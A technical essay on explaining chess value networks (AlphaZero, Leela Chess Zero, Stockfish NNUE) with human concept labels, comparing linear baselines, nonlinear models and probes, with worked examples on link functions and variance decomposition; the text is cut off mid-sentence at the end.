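# Linear and nonlinear probes for explaining chess value networks with human concepts

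## Chess value networks, concept labels and the unexplained remainder

A chess value network is a neural network that takes a chess position and outputs an evaluation, either an expected result or a score for how far ahead one side is. Chess programs, or engines, pair this network with a search that tries out moves and replies, and use the network to evaluate the positions where the search stops. Older engines evaluated those positions with a handwritten formula that had terms for material (the total worth of the pieces), king safety, pawn structure and other features. A value network learns its evaluation from data instead, and none of its weights are labeled with chess concepts.

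Researchers try to reconstruct the network's score from quantities that chess players already have names for. A weighted sum, the simplest method, leaves part of the score unexplained. More flexible models explain more of it, but researchers disagree about why. The network may combine human concepts in ways that a sum cannot express, or the flexible model may have learned some chess on its own.

### What the networks take in and put out

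DeepMind trained AlphaZero entirely on games against itself, without human games or labels. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) describes the network's input as a stack of 119 grids of 8 × 8 numbers. For example, one grid marks the squares where the side to move has its knights, and another marks the squares of the opposing rooks. The grids cover the current position and the seven before it, along with castling rights and move counters, and the board always faces the side to move. Twenty residual blocks process this input in sequence. Each block adds the result of its calculation to what it received and outputs 8 × 8 × 256 = 16,384 numbers, called its activations. Two output parts, called heads, take the last block's activations as input. The policy head gives a probability for every move. The value head gives one number between -1 (the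 side to move loses) and 1 (it wins), and its last step is tanh, a function that maps any number into that range.

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source recreation of AlphaZero. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) describes a convolutional network, close to AlphaZero's, whose value head first gave a single tanh output and later gave separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss. Leela now uses transformers, the architecture behind language models, with one token (one unit of input) for each of the 64 squares. Several interpretability studies use the same version, which has 15 layers and about 109 million parameters, according to Cruz (2025) in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*. Each layer has 768 activations per square, or 49,152 in total, three times as many as a layer of AlphaZero.

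*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) reports that the value head of that version compresses each square's 768 numbers to 32, joins the results from all 64 squares into one list of 2,048, and passes the list through a small network to get the three outcomes. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer Leela transformer with 191 million parameters, whose value head averages the activations over all 64 squares and passes only the average through a small layer. To measure the information available to that value head from the last layer, a probe should therefore use the average, not the separate squares.

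Win, draw and loss probabilities are awkward as a regression target, so researchers usually reduce them to one number. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) does so for BT4, another of Leela's large transformers, and Jenner and colleagues use the probability of a win minus the probability of a loss when they compare two positions. A position with 30% wins and 70% draws gets 0.30, and so does one with 60% wins, 10% draws and 30% losses. A study that regresses on the difference cannot distinguish them, even though only the second position risks a loss.

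The meaning of the score depends on the training target. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that Leela's value head learns from the final result of each self-play game, while its policy head learns from how often the search visited each move. Neither head is trained on concept labels.

Stockfish's network, NNUE ("efficiently updatable neural network"), is far smaller and built for speed. According to Pálsson's *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents* (2024), Stockfish evaluates about 20 million positions per move and AlphaZero about 20,000. An early version of NNUE had 10.5 million parameters in its input layer and only 17.5 thousand in the three layers after it (cp4space, *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine*, 2021). A later source file, Stockfish's *nnue architecture*, keeps this lopsided shape, with successive layer sizes of 3,072, 15 and 32. NNUE returns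 a single score and no move probabilities.

Two features of its design affect any attempt to explain that score. Pálsson and Björnsson (2023) studied version 14.1 in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*. In that version, the first layer feeds one of eight small sub-networks, depending on the number of pieces on the board. A second path carries piece-square values (what a piece is worth on the square where it stands) to the output through one linear layer. Part of the score is therefore a sum of piece-square values, and the rest comes from a formula that changes as pieces leave the board.

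### Concept labels

A concept label is a number or yes/no answer that a fixed rule written by a person assigns to a position. McGrath and colleagues allow any function of the network's input as the rule. Their simplest example returns 1 if the side to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise.

Stockfish 8, an engine from before NNUE, supplied 93 labels. Its handcrafted evaluation consists of sub-scores that can each serve as a label. Mobility depends on how many squares the pieces attack. King safety combines the enemy pieces bearing on the squares around the king with the state of its pawn shelter. Most sub-scores exist for each player and as a difference between the two, with separate versions for the middle game, for the endgame and for a blend that follows the stage of play.

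The researchers wrote another 116 labels themselves, and most of these are more concrete. A knight fork is present if a knight attacks two pieces of higher value and is not pinned (a pinned piece cannot move without exposing its king). A contested open file is an open column on which both sides have a rook or queen. Another label counts material, with one point for a pawn, three for a knight or bishop, five for a rook and nine for a queen.

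The concept labels differ in kind, which matters when they are used as inputs to a regression. Whether a file is contested is a fact about the position. The threats sub-score combines facts about what attacks what with a judgment of how much each threat is worth, so a network can detect every threat and still weight them differently. The "total" label is Stockfish 8's entire evaluation, so a regression that includes it already has a chess engine's full assessment as an input. A few labels are not functions of the position, because they record whether a capture on a certain square came next in the actual game.

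### Two regressions on one position

Studies that explain chess value networks with human concepts run two kinds of regression. A value regression predicts the network's score from concept labels, while a concept probe predicts a concept label from the network's activations. McGrath and colleagues ran both on AlphaZero, and Pálsson and Björnsson ran both on NNUE.

Suppose White has a king on g1, a rook on d1, a knight on c7 and pawns on f2, g2 and h2, while Black has a king on e8, a rook on a8, a bishop on b4 and pawns on f7, g7 and h7. (Letters give the column, counted from White's left, and numbers give the row, counted from White's side.) It is Black's turn. The white knight attacks both the king and the rook, so Black must move the king and then loses the rook. If the black bishop were one square away, on a5, it could take the knight and Black would come out a piece ahead.

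Suppose the labels in a value regression are the material difference, whether the opponent has a knight fork, and whether the side to move is in check. Both boards have equal material, a knight fork for the opponent and the side to move in check, so their labels are identical. A strong network would score them very differently, say -0.9 with the bishop on b4 and +0.8 with it on a5 (these figures and those in the table below are invented). Any model that has only these labels must give both boards the same prediction, however flexible it is. The prediction that minimizes squared error is -0.05, which misses each score by 0.85. Some of the unexplained remainder in a value regression comes from boards that share labels but differ in value, and only better labels can remove it.

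A fourth label marks whether the side to move can capture a knight without losing material in return. In each row, material is level and the other features are held constant.

| Opponent has a knight fork | Side to move can take a knight for nothing | Network's score | Weighted sum that fits the first three rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| yes | no | -0.9 | -0.9 |
| no | yes | 0.8 | 0.8 |
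| yes | yes | 0.8 | -0.1 |

The fork shifts the score by 0.9 against Black when the knight is safe, but has no effect when Black can take the knight. This is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one concept on the score depends on the value of another. A linear model cannot represent it because it multiplies each label by a fixed weight and adds the results. A least-squares fit would spread the 0.9 error evenly over the four rows, leaving an error of 0.225 in each. Adding a term that multiplies the two labels together, with weight +0.9, lets the model fit all four rows.

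Other models learn such combinations without anyone adding a term for them. A decision tree sorts positions through a chain of yes/no tests on the labels and predicts the average score of the training positions that ended in the same place. A test lower in the chain applies only to positions that passed the tests above it, so the tree can treat a fork differently depending on whether the knight is safe. A small neural network passes the labels through one or more layers of weighted sums, each followed by a nonlinear function such as clipping negative values to zero. With enough units, it can approximate almost any smooth function of the labels. Expressivity, the range of functions a model can learn, increases with the depth of a tree and the width of a small network.

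For a concept probe, the researcher runs AlphaZero on each of the same two boards, saves the 16,384 activations after, for example, the tenth block, and trains a model to predict from them whether the opponent has a knight fork. McGrath and colleagues use a weighted sum for numerical labels. For yes/no labels, they pass a weighted sum through an S-shaped curve to give a probability. The correct label is "yes" on both boards, although the activations differ because the bishop has moved. The value regression instead had identical inputs for the two boards and different targets. It does not use the activations, and the probe does not use the network's score. A probe that detects the fork shows that the activations at that depth contain this information, but not whether the fork affects the score. Cruz gives the same caution about Leela, noting that a probe can pick up information that the network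 does not use for its final choice of move.

Both regressions are marked in the same way. The residual is the actual value minus the predicted one. (McGrath and colleagues, when they hunt for outliers, use the name for the square of that difference.) With y for the actual values, ŷ for the predictions and ȳ for the mean of the actual values,

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where the sums run over held-out positions, which the fit did not use. A perfect model gets 1, a model that always guesses the mean gets 0, and a bad one can fall below 0. For yes/no labels McGrath and colleagues report accuracy instead, rescaled so that guessing gets 0 and perfection gets 1.

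Human concepts can leave much of a value network's score unexplained. Stockfish 14.1 still had a handcrafted evaluation alongside its neural network, NNUE, and that evaluation was the unweighted sum of 13 high-level concepts. When Pálsson and Björnsson fitted a weighted sum of the same concepts to NNUE's score, it explained less than half of the variation.

### What a richer model might be doing

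If replacing the weighted sum in a value regression with a tree or a small network raises R² on held-out positions, the value network's evaluation may contain real interactions between the concepts. Alternatively, the richer model may be using the labels to identify the type of position and then computing its own evaluation. A long list of labels makes this easy. Forty independent yes/no labels allow more than a trillion combinations, so two hundred labels, even with heavy overlap, come close to identifying the exact position. The target also makes it easy, because a strong network's score tracks which side really stands better. A regression that becomes better at chess will therefore move closer to that score, whether or not it evaluates positions the way the network does.

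Even the small product term in the table fits both interpretations. AlphaZero might detect both the fork and the bishop's ability to take the knight, then cancel one with the other. It might instead compute the result of the capture directly, without using forks, and the product would predict its score just as accurately. Held-out testing does not settle this, because it catches a fitted model that has memorised its training positions, but a model that has learned some general chess will also predict new positions well.

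A concept probe may compute a concept from the board instead of reading it from the network's own representation. A concept label is a function of the position, and McGrath and colleagues point out that a network cannot add information to its input, only arrange it so that a simple probe can read it. Much of the input also remains available in later layers. Each AlphaZero block passes on a copy of what it received, and they could recover each player's piece count at every layer. A sufficiently expressive probe could thus rebuild enough of the board from the activations to apply the fork rule itself, even if the network has no representation of forks. McGrath and colleagues therefore use low-capacity probes, and they fit the same probes to the raw input and to random targets as a check.

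A weak probe can understate what a network represents. McGrath and colleagues imagine a set of 64 activations, one per square, in which a positive value marks the square where a queen can be captured. They train their probes with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, and such a probe may keep only the squares where queens are most often captured. It would then score below 1 on a concept that the network represents completely. In his review of the wider literature, Pálsson finds that some researchers recommend simple probes and others more complex ones. He traces the disagreement to the unsettled question of whether it means more for a network to represent a concept linearly than nonlinearly.

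## Fitting the linear baseline

When a tree or a small network explains more of a value network's score than a weighted sum does, the size of the gain depends partly on how well the researcher fitted the sum. McGrath and colleagues fitted such a sum to AlphaZero, and *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* reports one for NNUE, Stockfish's network. Neither study provides a firm baseline for later research, because the first reports weights but no R², and the second gives two conflicting figures for what appears to be the same fit.

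### The AlphaZero regression

McGrath and colleagues start with 100,000 games picked at random from ChessBase, a large archive of recorded games. They compute the concept labels for every position, remove duplicates, and sample 100,000 positions for fitting and another 30,000 for testing. For each position they also record v, the output of AlphaZero's value head, using the network alone with no search. The regression then predicts v from a list of concept labels c₁ to c_N:

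v̂ = tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_N c_N + b)

The fit can adjust only the weights w and the constant b. If every label is a difference between the two sides, the prediction is tanh(b) when all the differences are zero. The value head scores the position from the perspective of the side to move, so b includes any average benefit of having the move.

McGrath and colleagues chose tanh because it keeps predictions within the value head's range and matches the head's last step. A weighted sum followed by a fixed curve is a generalized linear model, and the curve is its link function.

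Suppose the fit gives a pawn a weight of 0.2, a knight 0.6 and a queen 1.8 (invented figures), with b at zero. The prediction is then tanh(0.2) = 0.20 for a player who is a pawn up, 0.54 for a player who is a knight up and 0.95 for a player who is a queen up. Adding a knight to the extra queen raises the prediction only from 0.95 to 0.98, so the same weight has a different effect depending on the rest of the material. The ratio of two weights means the same thing in every position, because an extra knight always changes the prediction by as much as three extra pawns. McGrath and colleagues therefore divide each piece's weight by the pawn's weight and report piece values in pawns.

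They repeat the fit on checkpoints from different points in the million-step training run. They also train AlphaZero from three random initializations and sample positions three times for each, which gives a 95% confidence interval around every weight.

### Absolute or squared error

The closest fit depends on how error is measured. Ordinary least squares minimizes the sum of squared errors (the L2 loss). McGrath and colleagues instead minimize the sum of absolute errors (the L1 loss) because they found that L2 systematically underestimated the piece weights.

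The likely cause is that, among positions with the same labels, squared error pulls the prediction toward the mean score and absolute error pulls it toward the median. For example, among ten positions in which the side to move is a queen up, the network might score nine at 0.9 and the tenth at 0, because the opponent is about to win the queen back. The median is 0.9, which requires a weighted sum of 1.47. The mean is 0.81, which requires only 1.13, so the L2 fit would give the queen a weight 23% smaller. Positions from real games include many captures that the opponent has not yet answered, and the resulting errors are mostly in one direction, because a queen-up position can score far below 0.9 but not above 1.

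Pálsson and Björnsson tried both losses on Stockfish and kept L2. L2 gave slightly lower piece values, but both sets were close to the values in chess books, and the comparison between Stockfish's two evaluations came out the same. The choice seems to matter little for piece values, at least on their data.

The choice of loss matters more when someone compares models. R² is based on squared error, so a baseline fitted with L1 loss gets a lower R² than one fitted with squared error. If a tree trained on squared error beats the L1 baseline on R², part of the margin comes from the loss. Both models should be trained on the same loss. Reporting mean absolute error alongside R² is easy and shows whether the models' ranking depends on the measure.

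### What the weights were

The first fit uses five inputs: the differences between the players in pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. McGrath and colleagues keep only positions in which at least one of these is nonzero. Positions with equal material carry no information about what a piece is worth, so the filter is sensible for estimating piece values. But it would inflate an R², because the regression can't explain any of the variation among the positions it removes.

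After 128,000 training steps, the piece values had moved close to the conventional ones. McGrath and colleagues plot these values without tabulating them.

The second fit replaces the piece counts with six scores from Stockfish 8's handcrafted evaluation: material, imbalance (a bonus for certain combinations of pieces), king safety, mobility, space and threats. Each score is the difference between the two sides, with middlegame and endgame values blended according to the stage of the game. The scores have very different sizes, so McGrath and colleagues divide each one by its standard deviation. Each weight then measures the effect of a typical change in one concept, with the others held fixed. The weight also depends on the sample, because a concept that varies little in human games can get a small weight even if each unit has a large effect.

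At the start of training, no weight differs significantly from zero. The weights for material and space become significant first, at 2,000 steps. Those for king safety, threats and mobility follow after 8,000 steps but become substantial only from 32,000. Imbalance gets a small weight at 32,000 steps, which soon falls back to about zero.

Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a coauthor, provided a partly independent check on this order by reviewing games between versions of AlphaZero before he saw the other results. He judged that the version at 16,000 steps had a crude understanding of material and that the version at 32,000 had a solid one. The later version won all 100 of their games. He thought the main improvement from 32,000 to 64,000 steps was in judging king safety in unbalanced positions. His review supports the order in which the concepts appear, but it is not evidence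 about the size of the weights.

The near-zero weight for imbalance is hard to interpret because imbalance and material both depend on which pieces are on the board. When two inputs overlap, a regression can shift weight from one to the other with little loss of accuracy. Pálsson and Björnsson avoided a similar problem by leaving out the material and imbalance scores when they combined piece counts with simpler labels such as connected rooks, since those scores would have counted the same facts twice. McGrath and colleagues provide some further evidence that the weight is really small for AlphaZero. They could predict imbalance from the activations of early layers but not from those of the last layer before the value head.

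Neither the preprint nor the text of the journal article gives an R² for either value regression. The confidence intervals show that the weights are similar across repeated runs, but weights can be stable even when the predictions are far from AlphaZero's scores. McGrath and colleagues describe the material score as strongly indicative of the network's value, but they do not say how much of the value the six concepts together leave unexplained. Anyone who wants to test a richer model on AlphaZero's value head therefore has to refit this baseline first.

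### The Stockfish regression and its positive control

Pálsson and Björnsson sampled 100,000 positions from a dataset generated by Leela Chess Zero. For each position, Stockfish 14.1 computed 13 concept scores, the handcrafted evaluation built from them, and the NNUE evaluation. They fit a least-squares regression from the concepts to each evaluation. They used no tanh because both evaluations are scores on a pawn-like scale, not expected results between -1 and 1.

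They also repeated the piece-count regression. Relative to a pawn, the other pieces are worth slightly more than the textbook figures in the handcrafted evaluation, especially the queen, and slightly less in NNUE. In both evaluations, pawns become worth more relative to the other pieces as the game goes on. A single weighted sum averages over the whole game, so it undervalues pawns late in the game and overvalues them early, which causes some of its error.

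The handcrafted evaluation is a positive control, a case where the researcher knows the correct result in advance. It is the sum of the 13 concepts, so a regression on them should return an R² of 1 and a weight of 1 for each concept. Any other result points to a mistake in the data or the code, such as a missing concept or labels that use only middlegame values when the evaluation also blends in endgame values.

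The control is particularly good at catching sign errors. Stockfish 8 scores material from White's side, while value networks usually score the position for the player to move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, which uses the same labels on Leela, reverses the sign of the combined scores when Black is to move and relabels the separate White and Black scores as "mine" and "opponent". Without this step, an extra white rook would raise the network's score in half the positions and lower it in the other half, so the fitted weight for material would come out near zero and the network would appear to ignore material.

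The labels can be complicated even when the control is perfect. One of the 13 concepts, "winnable", reduces the score in endgames that are hard to win despite an advantage, such as those where each side has one bishop and the bishops move on different colors. The reduction is a multiplication, so its size depends on the score. Stockfish's programmers express it as a number to add, so the sum stays linear only because this label already contains a combination of the others. A study that drops "winnable" weakens its linear baseline, and a tree may then get credit for recovering a rule that Stockfish's programmers had already written. The control also would not reveal a mistake in reading out NNUE's own score.

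### Two figures for one fit

The paper's text gives a figure of under 50% for NNUE, but its breakdown of R² by concept adds up to a different total.

The breakdown uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among contributors. Adding the 13 concepts to the regression one at a time raises R² by some amount at each step. How much a concept adds depends on the order, since imbalance adds less after material than before it. A concept's Shapley value is the average amount it adds over all possible orders. There are about 6.2 billion orders, so Pálsson and Björnsson estimated the averages from a sample. The amounts in any one order sum to the R² of the full model, so the averages do too.

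| Concept | Share of R² for NNUE | Share of R² for the handcrafted evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 0.412 | 0.573 |
| Winnable | 0.187 | 0.147 |
| Passed pawns | 0.055 | 0.045 |
| Imbalance | 0.040 | 0.076 |
| Mobility | 0.023 | 0.035 |
| King safety | 0.019 | 0.086 |
| The other seven together | 0.013 | 0.038 |
| Sum | 0.749 | 1.000 |

The handcrafted column adds up to 1.000, as it should for the control. The NNUE column adds up to 0.749, which is higher than the figure in the text by about a quarter of the variance. Pálsson's thesis gives the figure as "approximately 50%" and reprints the same shares without commenting on the gap.

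Several simple explanations do not account for the discrepancy. Rounding could change a sum of 13 figures by less than 0.01. Sampling error is probably small, since the same procedure gave exactly the right total for the handcrafted evaluation. Overfitting cannot explain it either, because a model with 14 parameters fitted to 100,000 positions should do almost as well on unseen positions from the same dataset. Even if 0.749 were a correlation and not an R², the R² would be 0.56, which is still more than half. The two figures may come from runs on different positions or with different settings, but neither the paper nor the thesis states this. Pálsson published the code, so rerunning it should settle the question.

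For now, the linear baseline's R² for NNUE could be anywhere from just under 0.5 to 0.75. A small network that reached 0.70 on the same positions would greatly improve on the lower figure but fall short of the higher one. The higher figure seems more likely to be right because its control gave the expected result, but I would not base a claim about interactions on it.

Material's share is smaller for NNUE (0.412 against 0.573), but most of that drop reflects the poorer overall fit. Material makes up 55% of what the sum explains for NNUE and 57% of what it explains for the handcrafted evaluation. Pálsson and Björnsson conclude that the network puts less weight on material, and their piece-count regression, in which NNUE gives the larger pieces lower values, is better evidence for this than the drop in share. As a percentage of what the sum explains, king safety is still smaller for NNUE (2.5%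 against 8.6%) and "winnable" is still larger (25% against 15%).

The network can take the king's safety into account even when king safety has a low share. Pálsson and Björnsson looked at positions where the handcrafted evaluation and NNUE disagreed about which side had a clear advantage. The handcrafted evaluation often exaggerated the danger when a rook or queen could attack the king immediately, while NNUE evaluated such attacks more realistically. They conclude that NNUE has its own, better way of assessing king safety, which the handcrafted label matches poorly.

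The same inspection also revealed tactics missing from the 13 concepts. In one position, a white knight can jump to a square where it attacks the black king and a rook at once. In another, Black wins by promoting a pawn with check. NNUE's score reflects both facts without search, and the handcrafted evaluation's score does not. Some of the residual therefore comes from missing labels.

### The link-function trap

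AlphaZero's value passes through tanh, so a linear baseline that omits tanh will make almost any flexible model look better than it should. Raising the weighted sum from 0 to 0.5 adds 0.46 to the score, from 0.5 to 1.0 adds 0.30, and from 1.0 to 1.5 adds 0.14, whereas a linear model would add the same amount for each step.

Suppose a network only adds up the contributions of concepts and applies tanh. If one concept contributes 0.5 and another contributes 1.0, their separate scores are 0.46 and 0.76. Those scores add up to 1.22, which is above tanh's maximum of 1, and the actual score with both concepts present is 0.91. A regression with a product term would fit an interaction of about -0.32 between the two concepts, even though the network only added their contributions before applying tanh. A tree would fit the interaction too, by learning that the second advantage matters less once the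 first is present.

The size of this false gain is easy to calculate in a simple case. Let the concepts follow a joint bell curve, so that the weighted sum has a mean of zero and a standard deviation σ, and let m be the average of tanh² over the positions. The best straight line has a slope equal to the average slope of tanh, which is 1 − m, and its R² is

R² = σ²(1 − m)² / m

With σ = 1, m is 0.394 and R² is 0.93. With σ = 2, m is 0.635 and R² is 0.84. A perfect flexible model would gain 0.07 in R² in the first case and 0.16 in the second, even though the concepts don't interact before the tanh. The gain grows with σ because more positions lie on the flat ends of the curve, so a dataset full of decided games will show a larger false gain than one of balanced positions.

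Including tanh in the baseline, as McGrath and colleagues did, removes the problem when the network ends in tanh. This is usually safer than undoing the curve first, by replacing each score v with ½ ln((1 + v)/(1 − v)), and then fitting a straight line. Undoing the curve badly stretches the ends of the scale. A score of 0.99 becomes 2.65 and a score of 0.999 becomes 3.80, so a least-squares fit would depend heavily on differences between positions that are already won.

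The richer model needs the same treatment. A tree trained directly on v must use some of its splits to imitate the tanh curve, which can hide a real interaction when the tree is compared with a tanh baseline. A useful intermediate step is to fit a freely shaped curve from the fitted weighted sum to the network's score. Any gain at this step comes from the shape of the curve, and only a further gain suggests that the concepts interact.

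NNUE's score has no tanh at the end, so the shortfall that Pálsson and Björnsson found does not come from a saturating output. But when the score is measured in pawns, lopsided positions dominate R². Because errors are squared, misjudging a ten-pawn lead by two pawns counts sixteen times as much as misjudging a level position by half a pawn, although the half-pawn mistake is far more likely to change the expected result. An R² for NNUE on this scale is not comparable with an R² for AlphaZero on a scale from -1 to 1.

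Nobody appears to have published a linear regression of Leela's value score on concept labels, so there is no fit quality to compare. The closest work, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, takes the move probabilities implied by each layer and measures how much the Stockfish 8 concepts would change, on average, if those moves were played. This shows which concepts a layer's preferred moves tend to increase, but not how the value head weighs them.

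Someone running the regression on Leela should not assume that tanh is the right curve. Leela's score is usually the win probability minus the loss probability. Suppose the network produces the numbers a for a win, d for a draw and −a for a loss, and converts them to probabilities in the usual way, by exponentiating each and dividing by the total. The score is then

(eᵃ − e⁻ᵃ) / (eᵃ + e⁻ᵃ + eᵈ)

Without the draw term, this formula equals tanh(a). With d = 2, values of 1, 2 and 3 for a give scores of 0.22, 0.49 and 0.73, so raising a from 1 to 2 adds more than raising it from 0 to 1. A rescaled tanh can't do this, because each equal step away from zero adds less than the one before. The value of d also varies between positions. For example, an extra pawn is worth less when most of the pieces are gone and the remaining ones cannot force a win. A fairer baseline for Leela would probably compute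 two weighted sums, one for which side stands better and one for how likely a draw is, and pass both through this formula.

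## How concepts can combine nonlinearly

The residual of a weighted sum of concept labels includes both nonlinear effects of the labels and effects of features the labels leave out. A tree or small network given the same labels can recover only the nonlinear effects, so crediting it with finding interactions requires knowing how large each part could be.

### Three parts of the variance

Let v be the network's score and c the list of label values for a position. Many positions share the same c, and E[v | c] is their average score. Among predictions that depend only on the labels, this average has the smallest squared error, so E[v | c] is the best possible function of the labels. If L is the least-squares weighted sum of the same labels, the variance of the score splits into three parts:

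Var(v) = Var(L) + [Var(E[v | c]) − Var(L)] + E[Var(v | c)]

The first part is the variance that the weighted sum explains, and dividing it by Var(v) gives the linear R². The second, nonlinear part is the additional variance that the best possible function of the labels explains. The third is the average variance among positions with identical labels, which no function of the labels can explain. The parts add up exactly because the errors of a least-squares fit are uncorrelated with the labels. For the same reason, the second part equals the average squared difference between E[v | c] and L, so it cannot be negative.

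This exact sum no longer holds if the baseline uses a tanh curve or an L1 loss. But for any prediction f made from the labels, the mean squared error still equals the average squared gap between E[v | c] and f, plus the same third part.

Besides interactions, the second part includes the nonlinear effects that a concept can have by itself. Stockfish 12, whose source code Debian archives, gives an example. In the middlegame, a knight with two available squares scores 41 points more (in the engine's internal units) than a knight with one, but going from seven squares to eight adds only 5 points, so a single weight per square cannot reproduce these scores.

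The third part contains no noise, because a value network always returns the same score for the same input. Scores vary among positions with identical labels only because the network's input contains information that the labels omit. For AlphaZero, this information includes the seven previous positions and the move counters, so the network can score the same diagram differently in two games. This argument applies only to the network's direct output, because a search that runs on several processor threads can return different evaluations of the same position.

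Adding labels never increases the third part. If the labels uniquely identify every position, the third part is zero, and the best function of the labels reproduces the network's output exactly. A high ceiling therefore shows that the labels carry a lot of information, but not that the network combines concepts the way people do. The ceiling is also hard to estimate from a finite sample when there are many labels, because few positions share exactly the same ones.

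Pálsson and Björnsson's linear fit to NNUE, Stockfish's network, leaves between a quarter and a little over half of the variance unexplained, depending on which of their two figures is right. This unexplained variance is the sum of the second and third parts, and a linear fit alone cannot show how much belongs to each.

### A two-by-two example

Suppose we give each position two yes/no labels, for whether the side to move is attacking the enemy king and whether the queens are still on the board. Each of the four combinations covers a quarter of the positions, and all positions with the same combination get the same score. The scores are invented.

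| Attack | Queens on | Network's score | Best weighted sum | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.00 | -0.075 | +0.075 |
| yes | no | 0.05 | 0.125 | -0.075 |
| no | yes | 0.05 | 0.125 | -0.075 |
| yes | yes | 0.40 | 0.325 | +0.075 |

The mean score is 0.125 and the variance is 0.025625. Positions with an attack average 0.225 and those without one average 0.025, so the attack has a weight of 0.20 in the sum, and the queens have the same weight. A yes/no label that splits the positions evenly contributes the square of half its weight to the variance, here 0.01, so the two labels together explain 0.02, or 78%. The sum's errors are all 0.075 in size, and their square, 0.005625, is the remaining 22%, which comes from the interaction. The third part is zero.

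An R² of 0.78 could pass for a mostly additive evaluation. Yet the attack adds 0.05 without queens and 0.35 with them, seven times as much. Adding the product of the two labels, with a weight of 0.30, makes the fit exact:

v = 0.05 × attack + 0.05 × queens + 0.30 × attack × queens

The tanh at the end of the value head cannot explain the interaction. Undoing it would raise 0.40 to 0.42 and barely change the other scores, so the interaction would become slightly larger.

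The percentages depend on the sample as well as the network. Attacks on the king are more common with queens on the board, so suppose that 45% of positions have both queens and an attack, 45% have neither, 5% have only queens and 5% have only an attack. With the same four scores, the interaction's share of the variance falls from 22% to about 5%. When two labels nearly always go together, a sum can fit the common cases well and miss only the rare ones. A small gain from a richer model is therefore weak evidence against interactions if the dataset seldom separates the concepts. Sampling the four combinations equally makes the interaction easier to detect, but the resulting R² no longer measures the fit on positions from ordinary games.

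A missing label also changes the split. With equal quarters again, the score of 0.40 could be an average, with half of those positions scoring 0.70 because no piece guards the defending king and the other half scoring 0.10. The linear part would then be 42% of the variance, the nonlinear part 12%, and the part that the two labels cannot explain 47% (all rounded).

If a researcher adds a label for the missing guard, and that label applies to half of the positions in every row but matters only when there is an attack with queens on, the unexplained part disappears. The linear part rises to 53%, and the nonlinear part rises from 12% to 47%. Most of the new label's contribution is nonlinear because the guard matters only in combination with the other two features. Adding better labels can therefore increase a tree's lead over a weighted sum, even though the total residual shrinks.

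### Interactions inside the handcrafted evaluation

Chess programmers knew about many interactions long before anyone trained a value network, and they wrote them into the evaluation functions that now supply concept labels. The most general one concerns the stage of the game. De Groot, in *SF6 eval command output*, a post on a chess programming forum, quotes the line at the end of Stockfish 6's evaluation that produces the final score. In simpler notation it reads

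score = φM + (1 − φ)sE

where M is the sum of all middlegame scores, E is the sum of all endgame scores, φ runs from 1 in the middlegame to 0 in the endgame, and s is a scale factor that is normally 1.

The weight φ depends on material. In a copy of Stockfish's material code on Hugging Face, the program adds up the values of both sides' pieces other than pawns, clips the total between two limits, and rescales it to run from endgame to middlegame. According to the forum thread *SF' MidgameLimit & EndgameLimit*, one version set the limits at 3,915 and 15,258 points.

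Every concept with different middlegame and endgame scores interacts with the amount of material left. In the code that Debian archives, the penalty for a king on a side of the board with no pawns is 17 points in the middlegame, 95 in the endgame, and 56 halfway between the two phases. A regression with one fixed weight for "king on a pawnless side" would have to average over these values.

Both McGrath et al. and Pálsson and Björnsson used labels that hide this interaction, because each label is already a blend of the two scores. Pálsson and Björnsson mention the blending in a footnote and call it unimportant for their purposes, which is reasonable when comparing two evaluations in terms of the same concepts. But the blending matters when measuring how much of a network's evaluation is linear, because each label already contains a product with material.

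#### Drawish endings

The factor s lowers the endgame score in positions that are hard to win. In a made-up example where the middlegame sum is 1.0, the endgame sum is 1.6 and φ is 0.25, the score is 1.45 with s = 1 and 0.55 with s = 0.25. The factor multiplies the whole endgame sum, so with s = 0.25 an extra passed pawn, a safer king and a better-placed rook all lose three quarters of their endgame value.

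Researchers who extract labels have to decide how to handle the scale factor s. De Groot points out that Stockfish 6 blends the stages only once, for the total, and that its printed breakdown omits both φ and s. Anyone who wants blended scores for individual concepts must modify the program or blend the scores separately. None of the six scores in the AlphaZero value regression represents the scale factor, whereas Stockfish 14.1 reports its effect as a separate concept, "winnable". The weighted sums in the two studies therefore include different amounts of information about drawish endings.

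#### Imbalance

Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original programmers, explained the imbalance term in Ralph Stoesser's forum thread *Stockfish - material balance/imbalance evaluation* (2010). Beginners learn to add up fixed piece values, which is a linear function of ten counts, five for each side. Some rules that they learn later do not fit that form. Two bishops are usually worth more than twice one bishop, and if the bonus is half a pawn, the programmer can add

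0.25 × [B(B − 1) − b(b − 1)]

where B and b are the numbers of white and black bishops. B(B − 1) is 0 for no bishops or one, and 2 for two. Romstad's second example makes each knight worth 0.05 more for every enemy pawn, which takes the term 0.05 × (Np − nP), with N and n for the knights and P and p for the pawns. He generalized this to a polynomial with a coefficient for every pair of piece types, though he added that it never worked as well as he had hoped.

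The code in Hugging Face's *material.cpp* has the same structure. It multiplies the count of each piece type by a weighted sum of the counts of other types on both sides. The imbalance label is therefore a sum of products, and a regression that gives it a single weight includes all of those products without fitting interaction terms.

#### King danger

To score king safety, Stockfish adds up points for various attacking features into a total called king danger, then applies a nonlinear function to it. In September 2016, shortly before Stockfish 8, the programmers replaced a lookup table with a simpler nonlinear formula, according to the change note in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20160916-0630* (2016). A later note, in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20190409-1735* (2019), describes the function as quadratic in the middlegame and linear in the endgame, so the penalty grows quickly while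 many pieces remain.

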